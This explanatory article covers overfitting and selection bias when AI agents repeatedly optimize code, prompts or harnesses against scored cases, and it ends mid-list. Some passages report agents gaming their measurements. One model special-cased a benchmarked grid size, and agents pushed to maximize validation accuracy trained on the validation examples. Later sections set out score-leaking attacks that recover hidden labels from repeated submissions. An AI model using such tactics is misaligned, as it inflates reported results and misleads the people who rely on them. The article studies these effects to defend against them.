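# Overfitting and generalization when agent-built solutions are compared on held-out data

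## What does each set of data tell us about a solution an agent has built?

Overfitting is an old problem in statistics and machine learning. A model fits the examples it was built from better than it fits new examples of the same kind, so its performance on the old examples overstates how well it will do on new ones. The standard precaution is to set some examples aside while building the model and score the finished model on those.

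The same problem arises when an AI system does the work. An *optimizing agent* is an AI system, typically a large language model with tools for editing and running code, that repeatedly proposes a change to a piece of work, has it scored on example cases, and uses the score to decide what to try next. The piece of work, called the *solution*, is a program, a prompt, a trained model or a *harness*, which is the software around a language model that manages its tools, memory, context and calls. Because the agent uses these scores throughout the process, by the end they are usually higher than the solution will get on new cases. The size of the gap depends on what the agent could see of the example cases and on what else people used the scores for.

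### The search loop

The agent starts from a working version, proposes a change, and scores the changed version on a set of cases. It keeps the change if the score beats the best so far and discards it otherwise, then proposes another.

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is a small public example. The agent gets a script that trains a small language model on one graphics processor, and it may edit anything in the script, from the architecture to the batch size. After each edit, it trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks the validation bits per byte, which measures how badly the model predicts text outside its training data. If that number falls, the agent keeps the edit. It runs about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred overnight.

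Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, gives the keep-or-discard step as a formula. Write V(k) for the version in hand after round k, C(k) for the agent's proposal in that round, and T for the score on the cases in the search, with higher scores better:

V(k) = C(k) if T(C(k)) > T(V(k−1)); otherwise V(k) = V(k−1)

Under this rule the best score on record can only go up, whether or not the solution is getting better at its job.

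### An example: faulty pumps

Suppose a company wants a program that flags faulty pumps from their sensor logs. Each case is one pump's log, a few days of vibration, temperature and pressure readings, together with an engineer's verdict: faulty or sound. The company has 2,200 such cases. It shuffles them, hands 200 to an optimizing agent and locks the other 2,000 away. (Most companies would split them less lopsidedly, but a large locked set keeps the arithmetic clean.)

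The agent writes a program, runs it on the 200 logs, compares the flags with the engineers' verdicts, and revises. The score is the share of logs the program classifies correctly, so one log changes the score by 0.5 percentage points on the agent's 200 logs and by 0.05 points on the 2,000.

### Feedback, selection and reporting

Data can serve three purposes in a project like this. It can give the agent feedback on what went wrong and what to try, provide a basis for choosing which version to keep, and supply the figure that the company reports as the program's expected performance.

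The *training split* is the set of cases whose contents or scores the agent sees while it searches, even if nobody trains model weights on them. The *selection set* is the set whose scores determine which version is kept, and it often contains the same cases as the training split. The *held-out set* influences neither the search nor the choice of version, so its score can be reported as the result.

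In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which one AI agent tries to improve the harness of a second, with separate cases for development, validation and testing. The optimizing agent can read the inputs and outcome of each development case, along with a full trace of what the second agent did. For the validation cases it gets only an average score, which it can use to choose between versions. The test cases are on a server that it cannot reach. When it nominates a final version, the server runs that version three times on every test case and averages the results, without showing the agent this final score that it is trying to raise.

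Using one set for two jobs causes different problems depending on the jobs. When the same set is used for feedback and selection, the agent might read the log of a faulty pump that its program missed and add a rule to catch it. That rule may describe how bearings fail or only an oddity of that one log. The score on the 200 cases rises by half a point either way, so selecting by that score does not separate a good rule from a bad one. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) explains that it keeps a separate validation set because its optimizing agent has read the record of every training run, so training accuracy cannot show how well the agent's edits carry over.

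Wang and colleagues' own design shows how hard it is to keep the jobs separate. They search with 110 training tasks, all issues from Python code repositories, and select on 50 validation tasks. After each round, the agent receives a one-page summary that includes its validation accuracy and the identifiers of the validation tasks that its latest edit fixed or broke. The agent never sees the contents of those tasks, but the summary guides its later edits, and they acknowledge that validation accuracy can therefore overstate test accuracy. By the definitions above, their validation tasks also belong to the training split, though the summary gives the agent far less information than full records do.

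Choosing a version and reporting its score on the same data is a problem even if the agent has learned nothing about the cases. If the company scores forty versions on the same logs and reports the best score, that score is too high on average, because a version with a lucky score is more likely to rank first. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. In most of the runs that Ursekar and colleagues plotted, the nominated harness scored lower on the test cases than the best validation score the agent had seen during its search. They don't attribute this to selection alone, since the validation cases may have been easier.

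A single set of data often does all three jobs. The autoresearch README describes one metric and no separate text for a final check, so the user judges the result by the same number the agent worked to improve. *Meta-Harness* (2026) searched for a better coding harness on TerminalBench-2, a set of command-line tasks, and reported a 76.4% pass rate on that same benchmark, against 74.7% for a harness engineered by hand. The researchers argue that others openly tune to the benchmark, and that it is so small and expensive that a separate split would weaken the search. These reasons reasonably justify using the figure to rank systems that had the same chance to tune, but it is a much weaker predictor of performance on new tasks.

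In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), researchers split a later edition of the benchmark into 45 training, 10 validation and 34 test tasks. They searched on the training tasks, picked a harness on the validation tasks and compared it with the starting harness on the test tasks. The change was +1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, zero with GPT-5.4 and −1.4 with GPT-5.4 mini, for an average of +0.0. The researchers concluded that the search had overfitted severely. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but one test task is worth about three points, so the comparison could have missed a modest real improvement. The search may also have found less because it had only 45 tasks to learn from, which is the problem the *Meta-Harness* researchers wanted to avoid.

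### Three formulas

A is the starting version and B is the version kept at the end. T is the score on the training split, as before, and H is the score on the held-out set. M is the average score a version would earn over all possible cases of the same kind. Nobody can observe M directly, but H is an estimate of it.

A search has *overfitted* when its gain on its own cases exceeds its gain on new cases of the same kind:

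T(B) − T(A) > M(B) − M(A)

If the right-hand side is still positive, the search helped, but less than it appeared to. In the bad case, it is zero or negative. The excess on the left can come from luck or from *tailoring*, a real advantage on the training cases that depends on features specific to those cases.

The *generalization gap* concerns a single version:

generalization gap = T(B) − H(B)

If the score in question came from a separate selection set, it replaces T. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses the same quantity in terms of error, so the order of subtraction flips to the true error minus the error on the validation data.

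The *overstatement* compares two gains:

overstatement = [T(B) − T(A)] − [H(B) − H(A)]

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) defines this measure under the name "harness adaptation gap", and its experiment shows why the measure is useful alongside the simpler one. Language models built harnesses for playing ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. Each model then received the record of its harness's play on five development games and revised the code twice. Twenty other games had no influence on the building or the revisions. The scores below are averages over 27 such build-and-revise runs, on a scale that rewards finishing levels in few moves compared with human players. The second column adds the reported gains to the starting scores.

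| | Starting harness | After two revisions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five development games | 26.13 | 34.55 | 8.42 |
| Twenty held-out games | 24.54 | 27.34 | 2.80 |
| Difference | 1.59 | 7.21 | 5.62 |

The generalization gap of the final harness is 7.21 points, but the starting harness already had a gap of 1.59 points, perhaps because the development games happened to be a little easier. Subtracting the starting gap from the final one gives an overstatement of 5.62 points, with a 95% interval from 1.78 to 9.77. Any constant difference in difficulty between the two sets of cases cancels out in this subtraction. Calculating the overstatement requires running the starting version on the held-out cases as well.

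Ursekar and colleagues normalize the held-out gain by dividing it by the largest gain possible from the starting score, (H(B) − H(A)) / (1 − H(A)). On one of their tasks, the starting harness scored 0.341 and the best configuration had a normalized gain of 0.63. The raw gain was about 0.42, or 42 percentage points, so the 0.63 is not directly comparable to gains that other papers report in percentage points.

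Names for the data vary more than names for the formulas. Lehmann and Vahdati write of "development games", and Gallego of "in-distribution configurations". *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) uses the term "search set" and reports that held-out gains are generally smaller than the gains seen during the search, and sometimes negative. Bertran and colleagues have a "training set", on which the agent's scripts fit model weights, and a "validation set", whose scores the agent uses to decide what to try next. All of these serve as training splits or selection sets, except that Bertran and colleagues' training set does so only if the agent can read it. To interpret results on any of these sets, a reader needs to know who saw which data and when.

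### Overfitting without training

In ordinary machine learning, a model overfits through its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Lehmann and Vahdati's models kept the same weights throughout and only the harness code changed, yet the development gain was three times the held-out gain.

Code can store information about particular cases just as weights can. The agent in the pump example could write a program that contains all 200 logs with their verdicts and looks up each answer. It would score 100% on the training split and be useless on the next pump. More subtly, the agent could add thresholds and exceptions, each of which corrects the verdict on a single log. Even an agent that sees only scores can fit its program to those 200 logs, because every decision to keep or discard a change depends on them.

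Gallego found clear examples of overfitting in programs that language models wrote for graphics processors. The models' weights stayed frozen, and nobody asked them to game the test. For a Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing, GPT-5.5 wrote special code for a grid size in the measured set and left a slow routine for sizes outside it. The program ran 2.95 times as fast as the starting version on the measured configurations, but only 0.23 times as fast on the held-out one.

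An agent that sees validation scores does not always overfit to them. Bertran and colleagues let an agent write and revise training scripts for eight datasets, showing it only each model's validation score. The validation and held-out results stayed close together on all eight. They then gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. For several tasks, the researchers also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels, so the comparison is better evidence that agents can overfit under pressure than of what causes them to do so.

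### New cases and new kinds of case

The company's 2,000 locked logs came from the same shuffled set as the agent's 200, so the program's score on them is a good estimate of its score on further logs from that set. It is only weak evidence of how the program would perform on pumps from another manufacturer, or in a winter colder than any in the records. A *distribution shift* is a difference in kind or mix between the cases used in the search and those that come later. It can make a program perform badly even if the program has not overfitted.

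Wang and colleagues used two test sets. The first holds 108 Python tasks from the month after their training data ends. The second holds 107 newer tasks in five programming languages, only 20 of them in Python. Their best harness solved 42.3% of the first set and 37.7% of the second. The drop alone is weak evidence of overfitting, because the newer tasks may be harder under any harness. The harness's lead over the strongest rival methods is better evidence of how well it generalizes. That lead was 3.1 points on the first set and 8.4 on the second, so the harness kept its advantage when most of the tasks were in other languages.

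Whether held-out data contains new cases or a new kind of case depends on what the solution is for. Gallego's task descriptions specified programs that work at any setting, so an unmeasured grid size is arguably just another case, and failing on it is overfitting. Another of his held-out tests replaces evenly spread input values with inputs in which a few values are very common. On this test, a program by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 6.87 times the speed of the starting version to 1.02 times. Most people would call the change in inputs a distribution shift, though it also exposed a strategy that the search had fitted to evenly spread data.

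The two causes are hard to separate when the only held-out set differs in kind from the training split. The pump company can separate them better by also scoring its program on next year's logs. A drop in score from the 200 cases to the 2,000 then suggests overfitting, and a further drop on next year's logs, larger than chance would produce, suggests a change in the pumps or in how people use them.

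## How much of the best score is luck?

Suppose the agent in the pump example writes twenty versions of its program, and each would classify exactly 70% of all possible logs correctly. They will still get different scores on the agent's 200 logs, because by chance those logs suit some versions better than others. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest of the twenty scores will be about 76% on average. The company keeps the version with that score, but it will classify only about 70% of new logs correctly, like the others.

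### The size of the bias

As in Section 1, M is a version's average score over all possible cases. On n randomly drawn cases, the score varies around M with a standard deviation of √(M(1 − M) / n). For versions with M = 0.7 tested on 200 logs, the standard deviation is 3.24 percentage points, so about two thirds of such versions will score between 67% and 73%.

The best of K versions lies further out. Let m(K) be the average of the highest of K independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then:

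expected best score = M + m(K) × √(M(1 − M) / n)

For twenty versions, m(K) is 1.87, and multiplying it by the standard deviation of 3.24 points gives a bias of 6.1 points. With 2,000 logs, the standard deviation falls to 1.02 points and the expected best score falls to about 72%.

| Versions scored | m(K) | Expected best on 200 logs | Expected best on 2,000 logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
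| 4 | 1.03 | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 76.1% | 71.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 78.1% | 72.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 80.5% | 73.3% |

The bias from picking the best-scoring version grows slowly with the number of versions and shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. Picking the best of 1,000 versions on 2,000 cases inflates the score no more than picking the best of four on 200 cases.

### Shared luck and real differences

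Revisions of one program rarely make independent errors, because they share most of their code and tend to get the same logs wrong. If the 200 logs include more easy pumps than usual, all twenty scores rise together.

Luck that every version shares can't put one ahead of another, so only the part that differs between versions biases the choice. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two versions, the bias becomes:

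bias of the best score = m(K) × √(1 − ρ) × √(M(1 − M) / n)

With ρ = 0.5, the best of twenty versions on 200 logs scores 74.3% on average. With ρ = 0.9, it averages 71.9%, the same as the best of twenty independent versions on 2,000 logs. The scores still include the luck that the versions share, however. At ρ = 0.9, this shared luck has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the whole group could easily score around 67% or 73%. The shared error averages zero over many draws of logs, and it largely cancels out in a comparison with the starting version if that version shares it.

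Real differences between versions also reduce the bias, since a version that is well ahead doesn't need luck to finish first. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. With three equally good options, the chosen option's true value falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. The paper's figures for unequal options came from a faulty simulation and were too low. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports that if the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall is 0.54 and the analyst finds the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the shortfall is 0.07 and the analyst is right 98% of the time.

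### When luck leads to a worse choice

An inflated score doesn't lead to a worse choice if the highest-scoring version is also the best one. But luck can also make a search replace a good version with a worse one.

In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) tuned a classifier's settings on 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each. They used cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. Because the data were artificial, they could also calculate the true error. The average cross-validation error fell throughout the tuning, but the true error fell for only about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the tuning had begun to fit chance features of each dataset's 64 examples.

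They also compared two classifiers on thirteen benchmark datasets. One had a single setting for its sensitivity to all the inputs, and the other had a separate setting for each input. The more flexible classifier can match the simpler one by making all its settings equal, so with perfect tuning it could never be worse. In practice, the simpler one had a significantly lower test error on most of the datasets, and the flexible one had a significantly lower error on only one.

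Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often this kind of loss occurs when software tunes the settings of learning algorithms. They define *overtuning* in terms of error. In terms of scores, it is:

overtuning = highest M among the versions that have led the search so far − M of the version that leads now

A search can have a large generalization gap without overtuning, as long as the current leader is truly the best of the leaders so far. Overtuning means the search dropped an earlier leader that was truly better than the current one.

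Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven public collections of tuning runs. They measured the overtuning in each run as a fraction of the largest true improvement over the starting settings that any leader had reached. About 60% of runs had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of that improvement. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the starting settings. These percentages exclude the runs, more than a third of the total, in which tuning barely improved on the starting settings. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the runs.

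In a closer analysis of 14,400 runs on small datasets, the odds of overtuning were roughly half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500. Longer searches raised the odds, though the effect levelled off. All of these runs tried settings at random, so choosing by a noisy score was enough to cause the losses, even without an agent that learned from earlier results.

### A model of one round

Agents usually choose many times in a row, and each choice sets the score that later candidates must beat. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) models a single round of such a search. The agent writes K candidates, scores each on the selection set, and compares them with the current version, the *incumbent*. Under the usual greedy rule, the best-scoring candidate replaces the incumbent if its score is higher.

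They split each candidate's measured gain into three parts:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + individual error

The shared error arises because every candidate is compared with the same incumbent on the same cases. If the incumbent was unlucky on those cases, all the candidates look better than they are by the same amount. The individual error is the luck that differs between candidates.

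Let s be the standard deviation of the true gains within a round, and e the standard deviation of the individual errors. The *shrinkage factor* is the share of a candidate's measured lead over the average candidate that one should expect to be real:

h = s² / (s² + e²)

If both standard deviations are 3 points, h is 0.5. A candidate that scores 4 points above the average of its round is then probably only about 2 points better than that average. For the candidate with the highest score, the expected overstatement is:

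expected overstatement = (1 − h) × √(s² + e²) × m(K)

With four candidates and both standard deviations at 3 points, this comes to 2.2 points. If the candidates are all equally good, s and h are zero and the formula reduces to e × m(K), which is the calculation for the pumps. If the agent draws new cases for each round, the shared error drops out because it averages to zero.

This formula describes the best candidate before the agent decides whether to accept it. Accepting only apparent improvements adds bias when most proposals are harmful. Suppose the agent makes one proposal per round, each proposal truly lowers the score by 3 points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points. The measured changes are correct on average across all proposals. But the agent accepts a proposal only if the error raises its measured score by more than 3 points, which happens about 16% of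 the time. The accepted proposals appear to gain 1.6 points on average, although each one loses 3. Their measured gains are therefore overstated by an average of 4.6 points, or 1.53 times the standard deviation of the error.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested the model on small Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 intents (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each search started from one sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each round, the language model received its current instruction, a description of the task and four examples of its mistakes, and wrote four new instructions. The search used none of the 600 items held out for each task.

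In one group of runs, the researchers also scored every candidate on the held-out items. The first rewrite of the one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task. The average rewrite lowered held-out accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Accepting only apparent improvements adds bias when most rewrites are harmful, as they were here.

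They also picked winners on random subsets of the held-out items and checked them on the rest. With 16 items, only 1 to 51% of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate was real. The shrinkage factor predicted this share with an average error of 0.064 across nine settings and subsets of 8 to 256 items. They estimated the formula's inputs from the same data, so the result supports the form of the model more than its ability to forecast.

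A separate set of searches was a harder test of the prediction, because the expected distribution of true gains came from earlier pilot runs. For changes accepted in the first round, the average overstatement was 9.1 points with 16 selection items (predicted 9.0), 3.2 with 64 (predicted 3.8), and 0.1 with 256 (predicted 1.3). Some individual results were much further from the prediction. With 16 items on Banking77, the overstatement was 12.9 points against a predicted 7.0, though that figure is based on only four accepted changes.

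These searches were part of the main experiment, and Hu and Tang had written down its design and five hypotheses in advance. They ran each search for 20 rounds and repeated it with eight random seeds. The examples of mistakes came from a separate pool, so the language model never saw the selection items and couldn't write rules for particular ones. The table gives results under the greedy rule, in percentage points. "Gap" is the final instruction's generalization gap, and "gain" is its held-out improvement over the starting sentence.

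| Model and task | Gap, 16 items | Gap, 64 items | Gap, 256 items | Gain, 16 items | Gain, 64 items | Gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

(1.5B and 7B are the sizes of the models, in billions of parameters.)

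The gap was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points with 256. The researchers had predicted that it would shrink. The decrease was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance in the fourth, Banking77 (p = 0.058).

Their other predictions were less accurate. They expected larger selection sets to produce larger real gains, which happened on TREC but not on GSM8K. They also expected searches with 16 items to make the Banking77 instruction worse, as in earlier runs. Held-out accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, which could be chance, while the score on the selection items rose by 12.5 points. The last two hypotheses concerned stricter rules for accepting a change, and neither rule improved on the greedy one.

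### Lock-in

In the model, every round uses new cases, but most searches, including these, reuse the same ones. When cases are reused, the incumbent's score stays inflated by the luck that helped it win. Hu and Tang suggest that this can cause *lock-in*, in which every later candidate has to beat a lucky incumbent's inflated score.

Suppose the company's current program has a true accuracy of 70% but scored 76% on the 200 logs. The agent then writes a program with a true accuracy of 73%, whose errors are independent of the current program's. The new program must score above 76% to replace the current one, and it has about a one in six chance of doing so. If both programs ran on 200 new logs, the new one would score higher about three times in four.

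The same bar also keeps out harmful candidates that look good by luck. In the main experiment with 16 items, later accepted changes were overstated by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 points the model predicts for new cases. This is consistent with lock-in, because part of a later candidate's luck offsets the luck of the version it replaces.

It is harder to tell whether lock-in made the searches miss real improvements. In runs where the researchers scored every candidate on held-out items, 16% of the candidates in rounds 11 to 20 appeared to be real improvements, but only 1.7% scored higher than the incumbent on the selection items. Most of the apparent improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out comparison, so they may have been due to chance.

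Hu and Tang also tried drawing new selection items in every round, on TREC with 64 items. These searches accepted about twice as many changes but ended with a smaller real gain, 14.4 points against 21.3 when the items stayed the same. This is weak evidence that the higher bar helped, because there were only three runs of each kind and the runs with new items had fewer valid candidates. They don't claim to have isolated lock-in as a cause or to know its net effect.

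### Better starting points and other optimizers

When a search starts from one crude sentence, that sentence is easy to improve. When the newer Qwen3.5-4B model ran the same search, its first rewrite produced nearly all of the final gain. Hu and Tang therefore restarted the search from a competent instruction, the final output of one of the model's earlier runs.

They also tested two published prompt optimizers. GEPA rewrites an instruction after analyzing failures in a training pool. It scores its candidates on the same validation items throughout the run, then picks the highest scorer. MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of instructions first, then searches among them by their validation scores. For both, Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the instructions.

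The table compares the gain on the selection or validation items with the gain on the 600 held-out items, in percentage points.

| Search | Task | Selection gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Selection gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, competent start | TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, competent start | Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
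| GEPA, one-sentence start | TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, one-sentence start | Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, its own best program | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, its own best program | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, one-sentence start | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one-sentence start | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

When the search began from a competent start and used 16 items, almost all of the apparent gain was luck. The comparison for the Qwen3.5-4B search uses eight runs. The researchers added four of them after seeing the results of the first four, so they call the combined significance tests exploratory. The GEPA and MIPROv2 results come from five runs each and cover only the validation scores that the optimizers use to choose among candidates. GEPA's developers measured their published results on separate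 test sets.

A larger validation set made GEPA's own scores far more accurate but did not detectably improve its final programs. From the one-sentence start, the researchers gave each search the same budget of 2,250 scored answers. GEPA found 91 programs with 16 validation items and only 9 with 256. Scoring each program on fewer items allowed more search, which apparently made up for the poorer choices. MIPROv2, by contrast, chose from the same list of instructions in almost every case whatever the size of the validation set, and on TREC the larger set doubled its real gain. A small validation set can therefore be a sensible choice for search, even though its scores are a poor measure of the result.

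Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula predicts. One reason is that GEPA uses the validation scores both to build its pool of candidates and to choose from it. Hu and Tang did not test searches that write code or build agents. They point out that such systems often behave differently from run to run, which would add individual error and increase the winner's curse if the spread of true gains stayed the same.

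### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If luck gets harmful changes accepted, requiring stronger evidence should help. Hu and Tang compared the greedy rule with three stricter ones. The first applied McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which two versions disagree, and accepted a change if the difference would be unlikely to arise by chance. The second picked the best candidate on half of the selection items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The third, a *Bayes gate*, used pilot runs to estimate how good proposals usually are, shrank the measured gains accordingly, and accepted a change only if the estimated true gain was still positive.

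The gate worked well for single decisions on new items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average gate decision raised it by 0.28. The gate did better mostly because it accepted fewer changes, 8% compared with 44% for the greedy method. More than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful.

The advantage disappeared over whole searches on reused items. With 16 items, the gate ended 2.1 points below the greedy rule on average (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1), and confirming on the second half ended 1.6 points below. Both differences could be due to chance. McNemar's test lowered the 1.5B model's score on TREC by 7.4 points and the 7B model's by 12.3. In eight runs with each model, it accepted two changes for the 1.5B model and one for the 7B model, while the greedy rule accepted 22 and 19. Sixteen items rarely provide enough evidence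 to pass the test, so it rejected large real improvements along with the harmful changes. The experiment doesn't settle whether other acceptance rules would work, but it is a reason to test any such rule over complete searches.

### A small audit set

A company can correct the reported gain without changing how the agent searches. Hu and Tang set aside 64 items not used for selection and scored only two instructions on them, the starting one and the one the search had kept after 19 rounds. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a search with 16 selection items nominally uses to score its candidates.

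Across 151 such searches, the gain on the selection items was too high by 10.8 points on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. The 64-item audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. Shrinking each accepted gain by a factor estimated from the search's own scores needs no extra evaluations and removed most of the average bias. The typical error was still 10.7 points, because this method can't detect luck that all the candidates share.

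An error of 5.7 points is nearly as large as the average real gain in those searches, 6.2 points. The audit can show that a reported gain of 25 points is mostly luck, but it can't reliably distinguish a gain of 3 points from none. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain that small would take a few hundred items. The pump company has 2,000 locked logs. If the starting program and the final one disagree on a fifth of them, the standard error of the measured gain is about 1 point, compared with 5.6 points on 64 logs.

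## Does reusing the same data many times make the scores meaningless?

Most of the calculations in Section 2 assume that the agent could have written all its versions before seeing any scores. A real agent uses each score to decide what to write next, so its later versions depend on the particular cases in the held-out set. This is called *adaptive* reuse, and in theory it can inflate scores far more than picking the best version from a list fixed in advance, though the inflation has usually been small when the set was large and the agent saw only scores.

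### How scores leak information

Suppose the pump company lets the agent read the 200 logs but hides the engineers' verdicts and returns only a score. The agent submits a program, reverses the program's answer on one log, and submits it again. Whether the score rises or falls by half a point shows which answer was right. After repeating this for every log, 201 submissions in all, the agent knows every verdict and can write the lookup table from Section 1.

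*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that works without singling out cases. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept set agrees with the hidden verdicts slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

On the 200 logs, the best of 1,000 coin-flipping programs would score about 61%, and a majority vote of the programs that beat 50% would score about 90%. Both would get half of new logs right. The majority vote is the only submission in this attack that depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to inflate a score this much.

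For a fixed list of k programs tested on n cases, the largest error is roughly proportional to √(log(k) / n). Under the voting attack, it is proportional to √(k / n). Submitting a hundred times as many programs therefore makes the error ten times larger under the attack, but only slightly larger for a fixed list.

### Counting the programs an agent could have written

*Adaptive data analysis* is the study of how to draw valid conclusions from data that has already influenced which questions are asked. One of its basic results bounds the error by counting the different programs the feedback could have led to.

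The derivation starts with one program that someone chose without using the n cases. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its score T is more than ε away from its true average M:

P(|T − M| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For N such programs, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the individual chances. This step is the union bound, and it gives 2Ne^(−2nε²). Setting that equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for ε gives:

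ε = √(ln(2N / δ) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, all N scores are within ε of the versions' true accuracies. For twenty versions, 200 logs and δ = 0.05, ε is 12.9 points. That is about twice the average bias of 6.1 points from Section 2, because the bound covers errors in both directions for every version and assumes an accuracy of 50%, where scores are noisiest.

An adaptive agent doesn't work from a fixed list, but one can be constructed for it. Hold the agent's random choices fixed and imagine running it once for every sequence of replies it could receive. Each sequence leads to one program, so together they form a list that doesn't depend on which cases the company happened to draw. The program that the agent actually writes is somewhere on this list, and the formula applies with N as the number of possible sequences. If b bits are enough to describe the feedback, N is at most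 2^b. This is the *description-length bound*:

ε = √((b × ln 2 + ln(2 / δ)) / (2n))

The bound depends heavily on how much each reply reveals. A score on n cases can take n + 1 values. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that there are therefore up to (n + 1)^(k − 1) possibilities for the k-th program. With 5,000 cases and 50 submissions, ε is 20.5 points for the last program. If the agent receives only a yes or no after each submission, there are 2^49 possibilities and ε falls to 6.1 points.

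These are worst-case limits. A bound of 20 points means that the argument can't rule out a large error, not that one is likely.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the *Ladder* mechanism for machine-learning competitions, where a public leaderboard shows participants' scores while they are still working. The mechanism reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. It also rounds reported scores to multiples of the margin.

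If each new score must beat the previous best by at least one percentage point, a participant can receive only about 100 new scores, however many entries they submit. A list of when those improvements occurred and what the scores were is enough to describe the whole history. The same counting argument shows that the error in the best reported score grows no faster than the cube root of log(kn)/n. The guarantee can hold for so many submissions because it covers only the best score so far.

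A fixed margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also built a version of the Ladder that sets its own. It reports a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the case-by-case differences from the previous best. When they tested it with the voting attack on 4,000 hidden labels, the ordinary leaderboard's scores became strongly biased, while the Ladder's error was no larger than expected from the luckiest entry on a fixed list. They also tested it on 1,785 real entries to a photo-quality competition, but that competition had shown little overfitting, so the test showed only that the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

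*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw in the mechanism that allows severe overfitting when the sample is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of cases the mechanism needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The same concern would apply to a company that runs many agents in parallel and lets them share what they learn.

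### One bit per submission

In the version that Bertran and colleagues gave their agents, the agent never sees a score and learns only whether each submitted model beat the best so far.

Before the search begins, the researchers fix a maximum number of submissions, S, and a maximum number of improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. By the time of the j-th improvement, the only other information the agent has received is when the earlier improvements occurred, so the number of possible histories is at most:

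N(j) = the number of ways to choose j − 1 items from S − 1

Their example has 5,000 cases, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements. They divide the 5% failure probability equally among the improvements, so δ = 0.05 / 7 for each. At the first improvement, N is 1, so ε = √(ln(280) / 10,000), or 2.4 points. By the seventh, there are about 14 million possible histories, but ε has only doubled, to 4.7 points. With 95% probability, every score along the way is within its own margin of the true value. On the pump company's 200 logs, the margins would be 11.9 and 23.5 points, too wide to be much use.

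For classification, a sharper inequality accounts for scores near 100% varying less than scores near 50%. With it, the margins on five datasets ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points. The actual differences between validation and held-out accuracy were 0 to 1.9 points, all within the margins.

### Can a short prompt carry the whole strategy?

Blum and Hardt's attacker succeeds by building the hidden labels into the final answer. If ordinary research strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words, there is little room in them for information about individual cases. Bertran and colleagues tested this with agents based on Claude Opus, which trained models on eight datasets:

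- predicting income from census records
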